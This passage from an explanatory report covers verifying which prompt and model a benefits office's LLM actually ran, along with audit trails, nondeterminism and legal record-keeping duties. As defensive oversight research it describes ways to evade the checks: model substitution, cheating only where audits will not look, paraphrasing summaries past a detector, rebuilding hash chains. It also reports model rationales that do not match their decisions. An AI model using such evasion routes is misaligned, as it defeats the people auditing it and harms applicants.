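The formula assumes that the auditor draws requests independently and at random. Suppose the shortened prompt ran on one day out of thirty and affected 300 of the month's 9,000 files. If the auditor draws 300 files from the whole month, the chance of finding at least one affected file is above 99.99 per cent. If she picks one day at random and checks all 300 of its files, the chance is one in thirty. The office must not be able to predict her choice, or it could use the approved prompt just for the files she will check. For past decisions, she can prevent this by drawing her sample after the office has committed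 to its records.

The formula also assumes that a check never misses a deviating request. If a check detects such a request with probability d, the auditor must replace f with f × d. The check in *IMMACULATE* caught between 1.3 and 10.3 per cent of requests that ran with arithmetic that required less computation, and between 42 and 99 per cent of those that ran on a substitute model. Guo and colleagues give the example of a provider that cheats on a tenth of requests and a check that detects 1 per cent of these. Each check then has a 0.001 probability of detecting cheating, so the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it at least once, compared with 29 if the check were perfect.

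Random checks are unlikely to catch tampering with a single file. If an employee alters the prompt only for the taxi driver's file, a random check of 300 of the 9,000 files has a 3.3 per cent chance of including hers. The driver would need the right to demand a proof for her own case.

A check can also flag honest providers by mistake. Guo and colleagues estimate that theirs does so for fewer than one request in 100,000, a rate they had to model statistically because none of their honest test requests raised an alarm. They suggest running 3,000 checks a day and rejecting the provider only if at least four raise an alarm. By their calculation, an honest provider would fail on at most one day in ten million. A provider that cheated on a tenth of its requests would fail on any given day with a probability of at least 30 per cent, so its chance of passing every day for thirty days would be at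 most 0.7³⁰, or about 1 in 44,000.

Recording the scores slows the service by 1 per cent or less. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the answer, which is practical only because the provider produces so few proofs. The prototype generates its proofs inside an Intel sealed environment, although *IMMACULATE* presents its method as working without trusted hardware. A purely cryptographic version would not need that hardware, but it would require much more computation.

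Guo and colleagues tested changes of model and of arithmetic, but not changes of prompt. They also assume a provider that cheats to save money. This assumption would not fit the xAI employee who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025, since the new instructions did not make Grok cheaper to run.

### Tests from outside

A tester can use model equality testing without access to the server. As Guan describes it, the tester collects answers from a service and from a reference copy of the model the service claims to use, then runs a statistical test to check whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. Guan reports that testers using this method have found many services that deviate from the reference.

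Prompt membership inference applies the same reasoning to prompts. The tester runs a model with a known prompt and checks whether a service's answers have the same pattern. Suppose the benefits office's model refuses a test file 10 per cent of the time with the old prompt and 60 per cent with the new one. An auditor who submits the file 20 times should see about 2 refusals with the old prompt and about 12 with the new one. If she takes 7 or more refusals as a sign of the new prompt, she will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, whichever prompt is in use.

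This test works only if the missing sentence affects the result for the file used. A difference in results also does not prove that the prompt changed, since a new model or a higher temperature could have produced it. An applicant usually cannot send the same file to a benefits office 20 times.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a test that needs the provider's cooperation in advance but no access to its servers afterwards. The test uses the short summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show with their answers. The auditor secretly assigns each model a list of about 30 per cent of its vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the model use the listed words more often in its summaries. The provider switches on the add-on whenever the model writes a summary.

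The auditor later counts the listed words in a summary and compares the total with the claimed model's usual count. Suppose 200-word summaries from that model contain 90 listed words on average, with a standard deviation of 7. A summary with 62 is four standard deviations below the average, so it probably came from a different model.

Zhang and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights and set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag 1 per cent of honest summaries. The test caught an average of 97.5 per cent of substitutions on general questions, 99.9 per cent on mathematics and all of them on programming. The lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4 per cent. T5, a language model trained to recognise a summary's source without a secret word list, caught only 52 per cent of substitutions on general questions.

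The test performed worse when a provider tried to evade it. When the researchers put the summaries through a bilingual rewriting step, detection fell to 79 per cent on average and 57 per cent in the worst case. A substitute model trained to imitate the marked summaries passed as the real one up to 63 per cent of the time. The test also caught as few as 3.6 per cent of the summaries written by compressed copies of the smallest model.

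A false alarm rate of 1 per cent is high for repeated use. Among 300 honest summaries, the auditor should expect three alarms, and the detection formula gives about a 95 per cent chance of at least one. She therefore has to judge the provider by the number of alarms. If the provider had substituted a tenth of the 300, she would expect about 32 alarms.

The test does not cover the prompt, or even the answer, because a provider can produce summaries and answers separately. At the benefits office, it might confirm that the promised model wrote the summary attached to the driver's refusal even though a cheaper model had made the recommendation.

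### What a benefits office could do now

Apart from Apple's service, the evidence on these methods comes from experiments. AEX ran with a simulated model, and the agents in KNOX used tools that returned placeholder responses. The *IMMACULATE* and summary tests used openly available models on the researchers' own equipment. None of these experiments involved decisions about real applicants.

The office could still use the simplest parts. It could publish a commitment to each version of its prompt and, every evening, a commitment to that day's requests and answers. An outside auditor could then compare a random sample of the logged instructions with the approved versions, knowing that nobody had altered the records since.

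But this works only if the records are true. An office that ran the shortened prompt and stored the approved one would pass every check. A provider's signature on each request, as in AEX, would make this forgery much harder, because the office could not produce the signature itself.

### When the proven prompt is a bad one

Pauline Kim, a law professor, raised a more basic objection in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), a reply to Kroll and his co-authors. She argued that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often originates in broader social processes and not in the code. A similar objection applies to prompts. If the head of policy had approved the shorter prompt, all of these proofs could be valid and the taxi driver would still be refused.

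The results from KNOX support the objection. Its signed records can prove which judge, template and case led to a given answer, but not that the answer is right. The test pool contained 75 lawful and 75 unlawful transfers of personal data. When the agent under test used Gemma 3, the judge let through 18 per cent of the unlawful transfers that the agent attempted. When the agent used Ministral 3, the judge blocked 10 per cent of the lawful ones. Duddu and colleagues therefore treat the judge's accuracy as something to measure, because the hardware cannot prove it. In *Attestable Audits*, the model scored 51.4 per cent on a multiple-choice test run in the enclave. The attestation proves that this score is genuine, but anyone relying on the model still has to decide whether the score is good enough.

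*Accountable algorithms* presents procedural regularity only as the basis for investigating whether a system discriminates or breaks the law. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how useful that basis is.

An investigator who runs an office's prompt on 400 self-employed cases needs proof that the same prompt produced the refusals. Otherwise the office could hand over a better version and be cleared by a careful test. Willison had a similar problem with xAI's public repository, which was incomplete.

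The main risk is that certificates replace testing. An office with a small budget might pay for attestation and skip the 400 cases, or a caseworker might look less closely at a refusal that comes with a valid proof. None of these experiments included caseworkers or applicants, so they do not measure that risk.

The office could reduce the risk by attesting the test as well as the prompt. *Attestable Audits* describes a way to bind a score to a model and a set of questions. The office could replace the general questions with its own 400 cases, include its prompt in the test, and publish the score for self-employed applicants next to the commitment. An auditor could then see that the prompt in use was the one that passed. But if the caseworkers who prepared the answers had misunderstood the rule on expenses, a prompt with the same mistake would score well.

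## Audit trails and the reconstruction of a past decision

The taxi driver may challenge the refusal months later, after the office has rewritten its prompt, revised its policy manual and moved to a newer model. Proof of which prompt was in use would not be enough to reconstruct the decision. An investigator would also need everything else that went into the decision, the model's answer, and an account of what the staff did with that answer.

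### What the record must hold

| Item | What the office keeps | What it can settle in the driver's case |
|---|---|---|
| Filled prompt | The full text the model received, including her form | Whether the rule on expenses reached the model |
| Version identifiers | A hash or number for the system prompt, the template and the code that records outcomes | Which other applicants had the same versions |
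| Model version | The exact version that answered | Whether the office had changed models |
| Settings | The values the software sent, and any it left out | Whether chance played a part |
| Retrieved documents | The passages as they read that day, in order | Whether the manual's old wording misled the model |
| Tool calls | Each query, its inputs and the reply | Whether the income register returned receipts or profit |
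| Output | The model's raw answer and the outcome the code took from it | Whether the code misread the answer |
| Human edits | What the caseworker changed, or that she changed nothing | Whether anyone looked at the accounts |
| Approvals | Who approved each version, and for what use | Whether the office had authorised the rule |
| Final effect | The letter, the payment or its absence, and the dates | What the office has to put right |

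Software can fill in all of these fields and still leave a misleading record. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined 2,957 logged runs of AI systems on invented financial cases and reported several faults in the logs. The logs gave a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the software had never sent a temperature, so the provider's default applied. When the software could not find a permitted decision in a model's answer, it filled in "investigate" or "quarantine", depending on the task, and the log did not show that the software had supplied the decision. The software also rewrote the logs of cases whose decisions varied, and left empty lists where the tools' replies belonged. With logs like these, the driver's investigator could mistake a refusal that the software had filled in for the model's recommendation.

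A model's name does not always identify its version. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the researchers sent their main requests to "jev-latest" and did not log which version answered. They did log the version in a separate check on the same day, and all 2,250 requests in that check went to version 1.13.0, so the main requests probably did too. An office that discovered the same gap a year later would not have a same-day check to infer the version from.

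Retrieved documents belong in the record because they can influence a decision as strongly as the prompt. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested this influence by varying the outcomes written on past cases that models saw when deciding new ones. Decisions shifted towards those outcomes by 28 percentage points for one model and 31 for another. The figures cover only new cases that the model had decided the same way twice without seeing any past cases, so these were probably not all close calls. The estimates are rough because there were only 32 such cases per model, and the 28-point estimate could plausibly lie anywhere from 11 to 44.

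An audit trail also needs to record more than the names of the tools a model called. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in three runs and reached the same decision each time, so a log of tool names would show the runs as identical. But in one run it worded a search of past fixes differently and found nothing, while the other two runs found an entry covering 50 earlier cases.

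A record can also lose entries before anyone protects it. To test this, Khatchadourian ran two small models 48 times on invented accounting tasks and then deleted tool calls from copies of the records. Repeated runs of a case still matched each other exactly, because each had lost the same calls, and a format check accepted every damaged copy. A check for compulsory tools caught only the 24 runs in which a tool was compulsory. Comparison with a second log, written by the component that carried out the calls, caught all 48. Both logs came from the same program, so the comparison would have missed a fault that hid a call from both. The benefits office could do better by comparing its log with the income register's own list of queries.

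### An architecture for the trail

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail with three layers, called capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters send an entry to the log for events such as a test, a deployment, a change of settings or a request to the model. Staff add entries for approvals and waivers, recording the person responsible, the reason and the scope. The store layer keeps the entries in order and prevents anyone from editing them. In the use layer, auditors search the log, check it for tampering and export parts of it, and the log can also record those exports.

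Each entry has the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, and the hashes that link it to adjacent entries. A sector can add its own rules, for example that an approval must precede any deployment. The core has no field for the case or the person affected. An investigator could therefore find out what was live on a given day more easily than which applicants it affected, unless the office required entries to include a case number and a prompt hash.

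The design also covers chains of suppliers. A vendor that will not hand over its logs can publish a signed reference to an entry, with hashes and a few harmless fields. The office can then confirm that the vendor's entry exists and has not changed, without reading the rest of it.

To show that the idea is workable, Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library. It attaches to a common training program with a few lines of code, records requests through a web server, and has a command for entering approvals. They say it takes modest effort to add, but they did not measure its speed or storage needs, and no auditor tried to reconstruct a decision with it. The low overhead that Duddu and colleagues measured for KNOX is better evidence that logging need not be slow. No one has yet tested whether investigators reach the right answer faster with such a trail.

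### A hash chain with three entries

The library makes its log tamper-evident with a hash chain. It computes each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the hash of the entry before:

h₁ = Hash(GENESIS ‖ entry 1)
h₂ = Hash(h₁ ‖ entry 2)
h₃ = Hash(h₂ ‖ entry 3)

GENESIS is a fixed starting value. The real hashes have 64 characters, and the three-character ones below are invented.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
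|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March: the head of policy approves version 14 | GENESIS | a41 |
| 2 | 9 March: an engineer puts version 15 live | a41 | 7d0 |
| 3 | 13 March: an engineer restores version 14 | 7d0 | c92 |

If someone deletes entry 2 to hide the unapproved version, the check fails because entry 3 still lists 7d0 as the previous hash, but the entry now before it has the hash a41. The check also fails if someone changes the date in entry 2, because the altered entry's hash is no longer 7d0.

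The chain does not protect against someone who can rewrite the whole file. That person can delete entry 2, change the previous hash in entry 3 to a41, and compute a new hash for entry 3, say e15. Entries 1 and 3 then form a valid chain. Deleting entry 3 is easier, since entries 1 and 2 are valid without it. The chain also cannot reveal that version 15 is missing if the engineer never logged it.

Ojewale and colleagues write that recomputing the chain confirms that nobody has altered or cut short the log, but this holds only if the auditor has a trustworthy copy of the last hash from another source. If the office had sent an outside body the message "3 entries, last hash c92" on the evening of 13 March, the auditor would notice both the rewritten chain and the missing last entry. The paper's storage options include an outside timestamping service, which would provide such a record. Guan uses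 a similar safeguard for answers that arrive in pieces. The provider numbers the pieces, chains their hashes and signs the final value, so an answer fails the check if its end is missing.

How often the office sends out its last hash also matters. If it does so every evening, an employee can still remove an entry made that morning and rebuild the day's chain before the hash goes out.

### Rereading a case and rerunning it

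People use the word "replay" for two operations with different purposes. An investigator can rerun the surrounding software with the model's stored answers, or she can send the old request to the live model and see how it responds.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system of the first kind. It files each answer under a hash of the entire request, including the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions. When the software makes the same request again, it receives the stored answer without contacting the model. The benefits office could use this to check whether its code had misread "refuse unless the expenses can be verified" as a refusal. The method works only if the record is complete. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) requires fixed code and settings, and surrounding software that behaves the same way each time. It also requires a copy of every model answer, tool reply and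 outside input that affected the run, and a check that each stored answer matches the request.

The investigator needs the live model to find out what it would have done with the missing sentence restored, because that request has no stored answer. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, treats running an old prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment, and its recorder does not guarantee identical results.

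### Why the answer can change at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why the same request often gets different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely next word.

Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

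A provider's server processes many customers' requests in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the graphics processor splits up its sums differently for different sizes. A request sent at a busy moment can therefore produce slightly different scores for the possible next words than the same request sent at a quiet one. The most likely word usually stays the same, but when two words are almost tied, the difference can swap them, and everything the model writes afterwards may follow from the other word.

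Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The laboratory then replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first version of the new calculations and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, a widely available program for running models. An office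 that runs its own model can therefore get repeatable answers if it accepts slower ones, but an office that rents a model depends on what the provider offers.

### Repeat tests in finance and elsewhere

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on financial tasks such as answering questions about company filings and writing database queries. They made 480 runs, 16 for each combination of model, task and temperature. At temperature zero, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical text every time, but GPT-OSS-120B, with 120 billion, did so in only 12.5 per cent of runs. They conclude that models of this larger size are unsuitable for regulated financial work whatever their settings.

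That conclusion goes too far. The Qwen model that gave 1,000 identical answers with modified software is about twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B, so size alone cannot be the obstacle, though the Qwen test used a single question. Sixteen runs also give only a rough estimate. On database queries, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose to 31.3 per cent when the researchers raised the temperature, which should have made the model less consistent. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes one of the two models with perfect scores.

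More importantly for the benefits office, they counted two texts as different if a single character differed, but the driver cares about whether the decision changes. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) also measured differences in text, and found that GPT-4o mini's output varied about a quarter of the time at temperature zero. Many of those variations would not change a one-word recommendation.

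Tests that count changed decisions give lower figures, but these vary widely. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five decision models, which return a choice and a probability, by sending each the same 50 questions twice. Four never changed a decision, and the fifth changed 4 per cent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 identical inputs eight times each, and a single verdict differed from the majority of the eight about 2.3 per cent of the time. In the study that used "jev-latest", a language model called Luna changed its verdict on 11 of 82 pairs, or 13 per cent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two models reversed about 14 per cent of their verdicts at temperature 1.

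Decisions that involve several steps can be less stable. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian had GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each decide 100 invented financial cases three times in July 2026. On average, 94 to 95 per cent of a case's runs gave its most common decision. With three runs per case, this means that one run differed from the other two in about 15 to 17 per cent of cases. The sequence of tool calls, with their inputs and results, was much less stable, at 45 to 52 per cent.

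The number of repeats also affects such figures. Suppose a model gives one decision in 90 per cent of runs and another in 10 per cent. Three runs will all agree 73 per cent of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs only 43 per cent. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian found complete agreement on 64 to 100 per cent of cases, but some models had three runs per case and others eight, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models.

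Agreement between runs also does not make a decision right. In one of the accounting tasks, a model chose "investigate" in all three runs although the written rule required "escalate". If the prompt lacked the rule on expenses, a model could refuse the taxi driver just as consistently.

### When the provider retires the model

If the provider withdraws the model before the driver appeals, the investigator can still read the record and rerun the office's software with the stored answers. A caseworker can still decide the application from the accounts. But nobody can then test whether the missing sentence changed the model's recommendation.

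Running the case on the provider's newer model tests a different decision system. *Value Leakage* showed that a new version can respond differently to the same instruction, so a correct result for the driver's expenses on the newer model does not show that the older model handled them correctly.

An office with an openly available model can keep a copy of the weights, identified by a hash. It would also have to keep the software and suitable hardware, because a different graphics processor or software version may change the results, according to Thinking Machines Lab. An office that rents its model can, before the model is withdrawn, run its fixed test cases and the cases from disputed decisions several times under every prompt version it has used with that model, and store the answers. The stored answers will help later investigators only with questions that somebody thought to ask while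 the model was still available.

### Why a stated reason does not prove the cause

The record may contain the model's explanation of its decision, such as "income of 3,000 euros exceeds the limit". The model writes this explanation in the same way as the decision, one likely word after another, which does not guarantee that the explanation describes the calculation behind the decision. In the mortgage experiment, for example, GPT-4 Turbo's account of its lending decisions did not match its results. Khatchadourian therefore treats a written rationale as output that outsiders can read, not as verified access to the model's computation.

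A stated reason can also affect the next decision. *DFAH-Bench* includes a bank task in which one model proposed granting a customer a referral and another checked the proposal. When the file showed that the offer had expired, the checking model still approved 18 of 20 proposals that came with the first model's reasoning, but only 1 of 20 when the researchers removed that reasoning. The researchers chose this task because it looked interesting, and removing the reasoning also shortened the file, so the effect may not be as large in other cases. Even so, an investigator should know whether the caseworker who confirmed the driver's refusal had read the model's explanation first.

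The investigator can check the explanation against the file. It gives the driver's takings correctly as 3,000 euros, but the accounts show that the comparison with the limit was wrong. This is enough to correct the decision, whatever happened inside the model. To find out whether the takings caused the refusal, the investigator has to change them and run the case again. Suppose the model refuses the original file in 12 of 20 runs. If it refuses in 2 of 20 when the form shows takings of 1,400 euros and the same expenses, the takings matter. If it still refuses in 12, the cause may lie elsewhere, perhaps in the driver's free-text remarks.

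Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for the whole audit trail, which can show that a change came before a decision but not that the change caused it.

### Finding the affected decisions

Suppose the benefits office runs its prompt on four servers. An engineer installs a faulty version on one of them, with last year's income limit of 1,450 euros instead of 1,500. Four days pass before anyone notices.

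The office decided 1,200 applications in those four days. If its log gives only the dates of the change, all 1,200 are suspect. If each decision carries the identifier of the prompt that produced it, the office can pick out the 300 that went through the faulty server. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing 300 files instead of 1,200 saves caseworkers 300 hours. This works only if the identifier comes from the text that each server actually sends.

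The office reruns the 300 applications with the correct prompt, and 18 recommendations change. Some of these would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. If earlier tests show that 2 per cent of recommendations change when the same prompt runs twice (the baseline for the flip rate), the office should expect about 6 changes from noise and can attribute about 12 to the wrong limit. Noise alone would produce at least 18 changes in fewer than one in 10,000 such reruns.

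That reasoning depends heavily on the 2 per cent baseline. With a baseline of 5 per cent, the office would expect 15 changes from noise, and 18 would be weak evidence that the wrong limit had affected anyone. Since published figures run from zero to about 14 per cent, the office has to measure the baseline on its own files.

The office also can't work out from the calculation which 12 of the 18 people the wrong limit affected, so a caseworker has to examine all 18. An unchanged recommendation doesn't show that the original decision was right. If the faulty prompt refused an applicant with an income of 1,480 euros, and the correct prompt also refuses him by mistake in one run out of ten, there is a 10 per cent chance that a single rerun will repeat the error and hide it. It is safer for the office to search the 300 records for every refused applicant with a stored income above 1,450 and up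 to 1,500 euros, and have a caseworker look at each one whatever the rerun recommends.

The office's identifiers for the prompt and model version do not help when the fault lies with the provider. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a September 2025 report by Anthropic that an error in its sampling software had caused anomalies in Claude's answers, but only for certain batch sizes. Good and bad answers would have carried the same identifiers. Only the provider could narrow down the affected requests, and the office could match them to applicants only if it had kept the time and identifier of each request.

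### Full records and privacy

A record that lets an outsider reconstruct the driver's case contains her accounts, her household details and whatever she wrote in the remarks box. Ojewale and colleagues advise organisations to log as little personal content as possible and to prefer metadata to raw text. By default, their library stores hashes of requests and answers and hides the optional short preview.

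Keeping only a hash protects applicants but makes most of the reconstruction impossible. A hash can confirm that a text someone produces is the original, but nobody can recover the driver's form from the hash. As *Replayable Financial Agents* points out, a hash can reveal that a value has changed without explaining the change. A short entry such as an income also needs a secret random number added before hashing, as in a cryptographic commitment.

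Removing the driver's name from the stored prompt could remove information that affected the decision, since the mortgage experiment found that names alone could shift interest rates. An investigator with the redacted version could not test whether her name had mattered, and a rerun would use a different input from the original.

Separate storage avoids most of this conflict. The office puts the hash, the version identifiers and the approvals in the chained log, which many people may read. It keeps the full text encrypted in another system, which opens only for a named case and records who looked. *Pollard* (2026) divides research data in a similar way, using hashes to link the published results to raw inputs that the researchers keep private. When the legal retention period ends, the office can delete the driver's file and its key without invalidating the chain. The office can then still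 prove that a decision took place under version 15, but it can no longer reconstruct that decision.

The separate store is an attractive target because it holds every applicant's papers and the office's fraud checks in one place. The benefits office should therefore give the store its own passwords, and the program that writes to it should not be able to change or delete what is already there.

Disk space costs little. If the text of each case is 200 kilobytes, 9,000 cases a month come to 1.8 gigabytes. The office can save each version of the policy manual once and refer to it by hash. The larger cost is probably staff time for controlling access, handling deletions and searching the records. Services with heavy traffic have a harder task. Ojewale and colleagues expect them to produce millions of entries that people can only use with good search tools.

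The log's design also affects the caseworkers. The log might record how long the caseworker had the file open before she confirmed the refusal, to help establish whether anyone examined the driver's accounts. Her manager could use the same figure to rank staff by speed, which would push them to confirm refusals faster. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using such logs to surveil workers, and the office could allow access to these times only for investigating a particular case.

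## Legal duties to keep records and rights to contest decisions

The taxi driver is unlikely to sue over a benefit of a few hundred euros a month, so she depends on rules that apply without a lawsuit. Those rules determine what the office must record, what it must tell her and who must review her case.

### What contest rights are for

Legal scholars raised these problems long before offices used language models. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) asked whether automated government systems in the US still gave people due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. She argued that programmers inevitably alter established rules when they turn them into code, and that neither the public nor the courts can review the changes. In Colorado, for example, programmers built about 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Hearings were a weak remedy because people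 got no meaningful notice of the reasons for a decision, and hearing officers tended to presume the computer was right.

US courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by weighing the person's interest, and the chance that an extra safeguard would prevent an error, against the cost. The test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. Citron objected that finding a fault in a computer system has a high fixed cost, while the benefit of correcting it builds up over many cases. Suppose an expert would charge 60,000 euros to find out why the benefits office refused the driver, whose benefit is worth 4,800 euros a year. The investigation looks wasteful if it helps only her. But if a faulty prompt causes 68 wrongful refusals a month, 816 people are refused in a year, and together they lose about 3.9 million euros a year.

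Citron therefore wanted officials to use systematic quality control to do some of the checking that claimants can no longer do themselves. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, observed that US proposals had come to focus largely on such system-wide control, and argued that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions as well. They place such rights on two scales. One runs from precise rules, such as a 30-day deadline, to broad standards, such as "meaningful" review. The other runs from procedural to substantive rights. A procedural right gets the driver a second look at her file, while a substantive one would let her insist that the office subtract her expenses.

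Rights to contest decisions are hard to use without records. People struggled to challenge early automated benefit decisions because the systems had no audit trails, according to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020).

### Whether record-keeping duties cover the prompt

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Under article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

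None of these articles mentions prompts. Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as systems that recognise faces in a crowd. For a benefits office, an "event" could mean every filled prompt and every change of wording, or just a time and an answer. The broader reading fits the article's purpose better, because nobody could trace a modification from a list of answers. Still, an office could log only times and answers and claim to comply until a regulator, a court or a technical standard settled the question.

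The act's documentation duties probably cover the prompt. The provider must describe the system's general logic, its key design choices and relevant changes over its lifetime, and keep the description for ten years. An office that writes its own prompt for a general-purpose model probably counts as a provider, because it gives the model a high-risk purpose. It would then have to document the sentence on business expenses and the edit that removed it. But the documentation describes the system as a whole, so it doesn't have to show which version of the prompt was used on the driver's file.

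Colorado's new law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, comes closer to mentioning the configuration explicitly. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, public benefits and a few other fields. Developers must keep version identifiers, changelogs and notices of material updates for at least three years. A change to "default settings" counts as a material update if the developer should know that it is likely to affect the output. A vendor that shortened a system prompt supplied with its product would probably have to log the change and tell the benefits office.

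The duty is looser for deployers, who often write the prompt. For at least three years after each decision, they must keep the records needed to show compliance, which "may include" version identifiers and changelogs. The office's own employee made the edit that harmed the driver, so the vendor's changelog would not include it, and the office could argue that it had no duty to keep a changelog of its own.

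Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before a system goes live, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire. It includes questions on whether the audit trail will identify the exact version of the system behind each decision and whether the department will record modifications. These records would give the driver's investigator nearly all the information needed, provided that the department treats a new prompt as a new version. A department that answers no earns fewer points for reducing risk, but doing so does not by itself breach the directive.

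FINRA, which supervises US brokerage firms, suggests in its oversight report for 2026 that firms store prompt and output logs and track which model version they used and when. This advice creates no new legal duty. The ordinary record rules require a firm to keep an AI-written message to a customer, but they do not clearly cover the prompts used to write it.

Since October 2025, a California employment regulation has required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years. The regulation doesn't use the word "prompt", but the data it covers includes data used to customise a system for a particular employer, which could include a recruiter's system prompt.

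### What an applicant may find out

These duties mostly produce records for regulators. In the EU, the driver can request information herself under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her personal data and, for automated decisions that fall under article 22, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice explained that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer could understand. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending a complex formula would not.

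The office could explain a language model's recommendation in this way by rerunning the driver's file with different takings and telling her how the result changed. She would learn that her takings counted against her, but the test would not reveal the missing sentence. To notice the mistake, she would still have to know that the legal test is profit.

The credit agency had also relied on trade secrets. According to the Court, a company that does so must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in each case. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. A vendor that called its prompt secret might therefore keep it from the driver, but not from the authority or court that decides whether she may see it.

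Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it applies even if a caseworker makes the decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The office could comply by writing that the model had recommended a refusal because of her income, without mentioning the prompt.

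In Colorado, a deployer has 30 days to describe an unfavourable decision to the person affected and explain the decision system's role in it. The deployer must also tell the person how to request more information, including the system's version number. That number could show an applicant that the deployer had used different versions of the prompt to assess her and another applicant, but only if the number changes whenever the prompt does.

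The state's draft regulations, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would make the notice more specific. A deployer could cite an applicant's credit score and length of employment, but could not just refer to its "internal standards or policies". If a risk score was a principal reason, the deployer would have to disclose the score. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) warned employers that they will not be able to use a tool if its vendor cannot supply the principal reasons for an individual output.

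The draft also requires notices to be accurate. An office that copied the model's explanation into its letter would therefore take a legal risk, since a model's stated reason may not be the real cause.

The draft is also relevant to prompts, because it would require developers to give deployers the instructions they need to "instruct, control, modify, and adjust" the system. It would also cover what the law blog Byte Back (2026) calls midstream developers, such as a company that builds a screening tool on another company's language model. They would have to collect the original developer's documentation and pass it on. This should help an office at the end of a long supply chain, but the draft does not expressly require midstream developers to hand over their own prompts.

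Colorado gives more protection to trade secrets than the EU does. A deployer may withhold them from an applicant if it tells her it is doing so, and the act provides no procedure for a court or authority to weigh her interest against the company's.

In memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told US federal agencies to obtain documentation from language model vendors so that the agencies could check the models for truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The executive order behind the memorandum lets vendors disclose a system prompt as part of that evidence. The disclosure goes to the agency as a customer, not to applicants, and it does not cover instructions that the agency writes itself.

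### Human review and the power to reverse an output

Under article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A caseworker at the office can reverse the decision to refuse the driver, but article 14 does not oblige her to do so when the driver asks.

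The driver's own right comes from GDPR article 22. It prohibits decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract requires them, the person consents or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. A benefits office would normally rely on a law, which must contain suitable safeguards.

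The United Kingdom has moved away from this prohibition. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. But they must inform the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The new rules do not require anyone to keep prompts.

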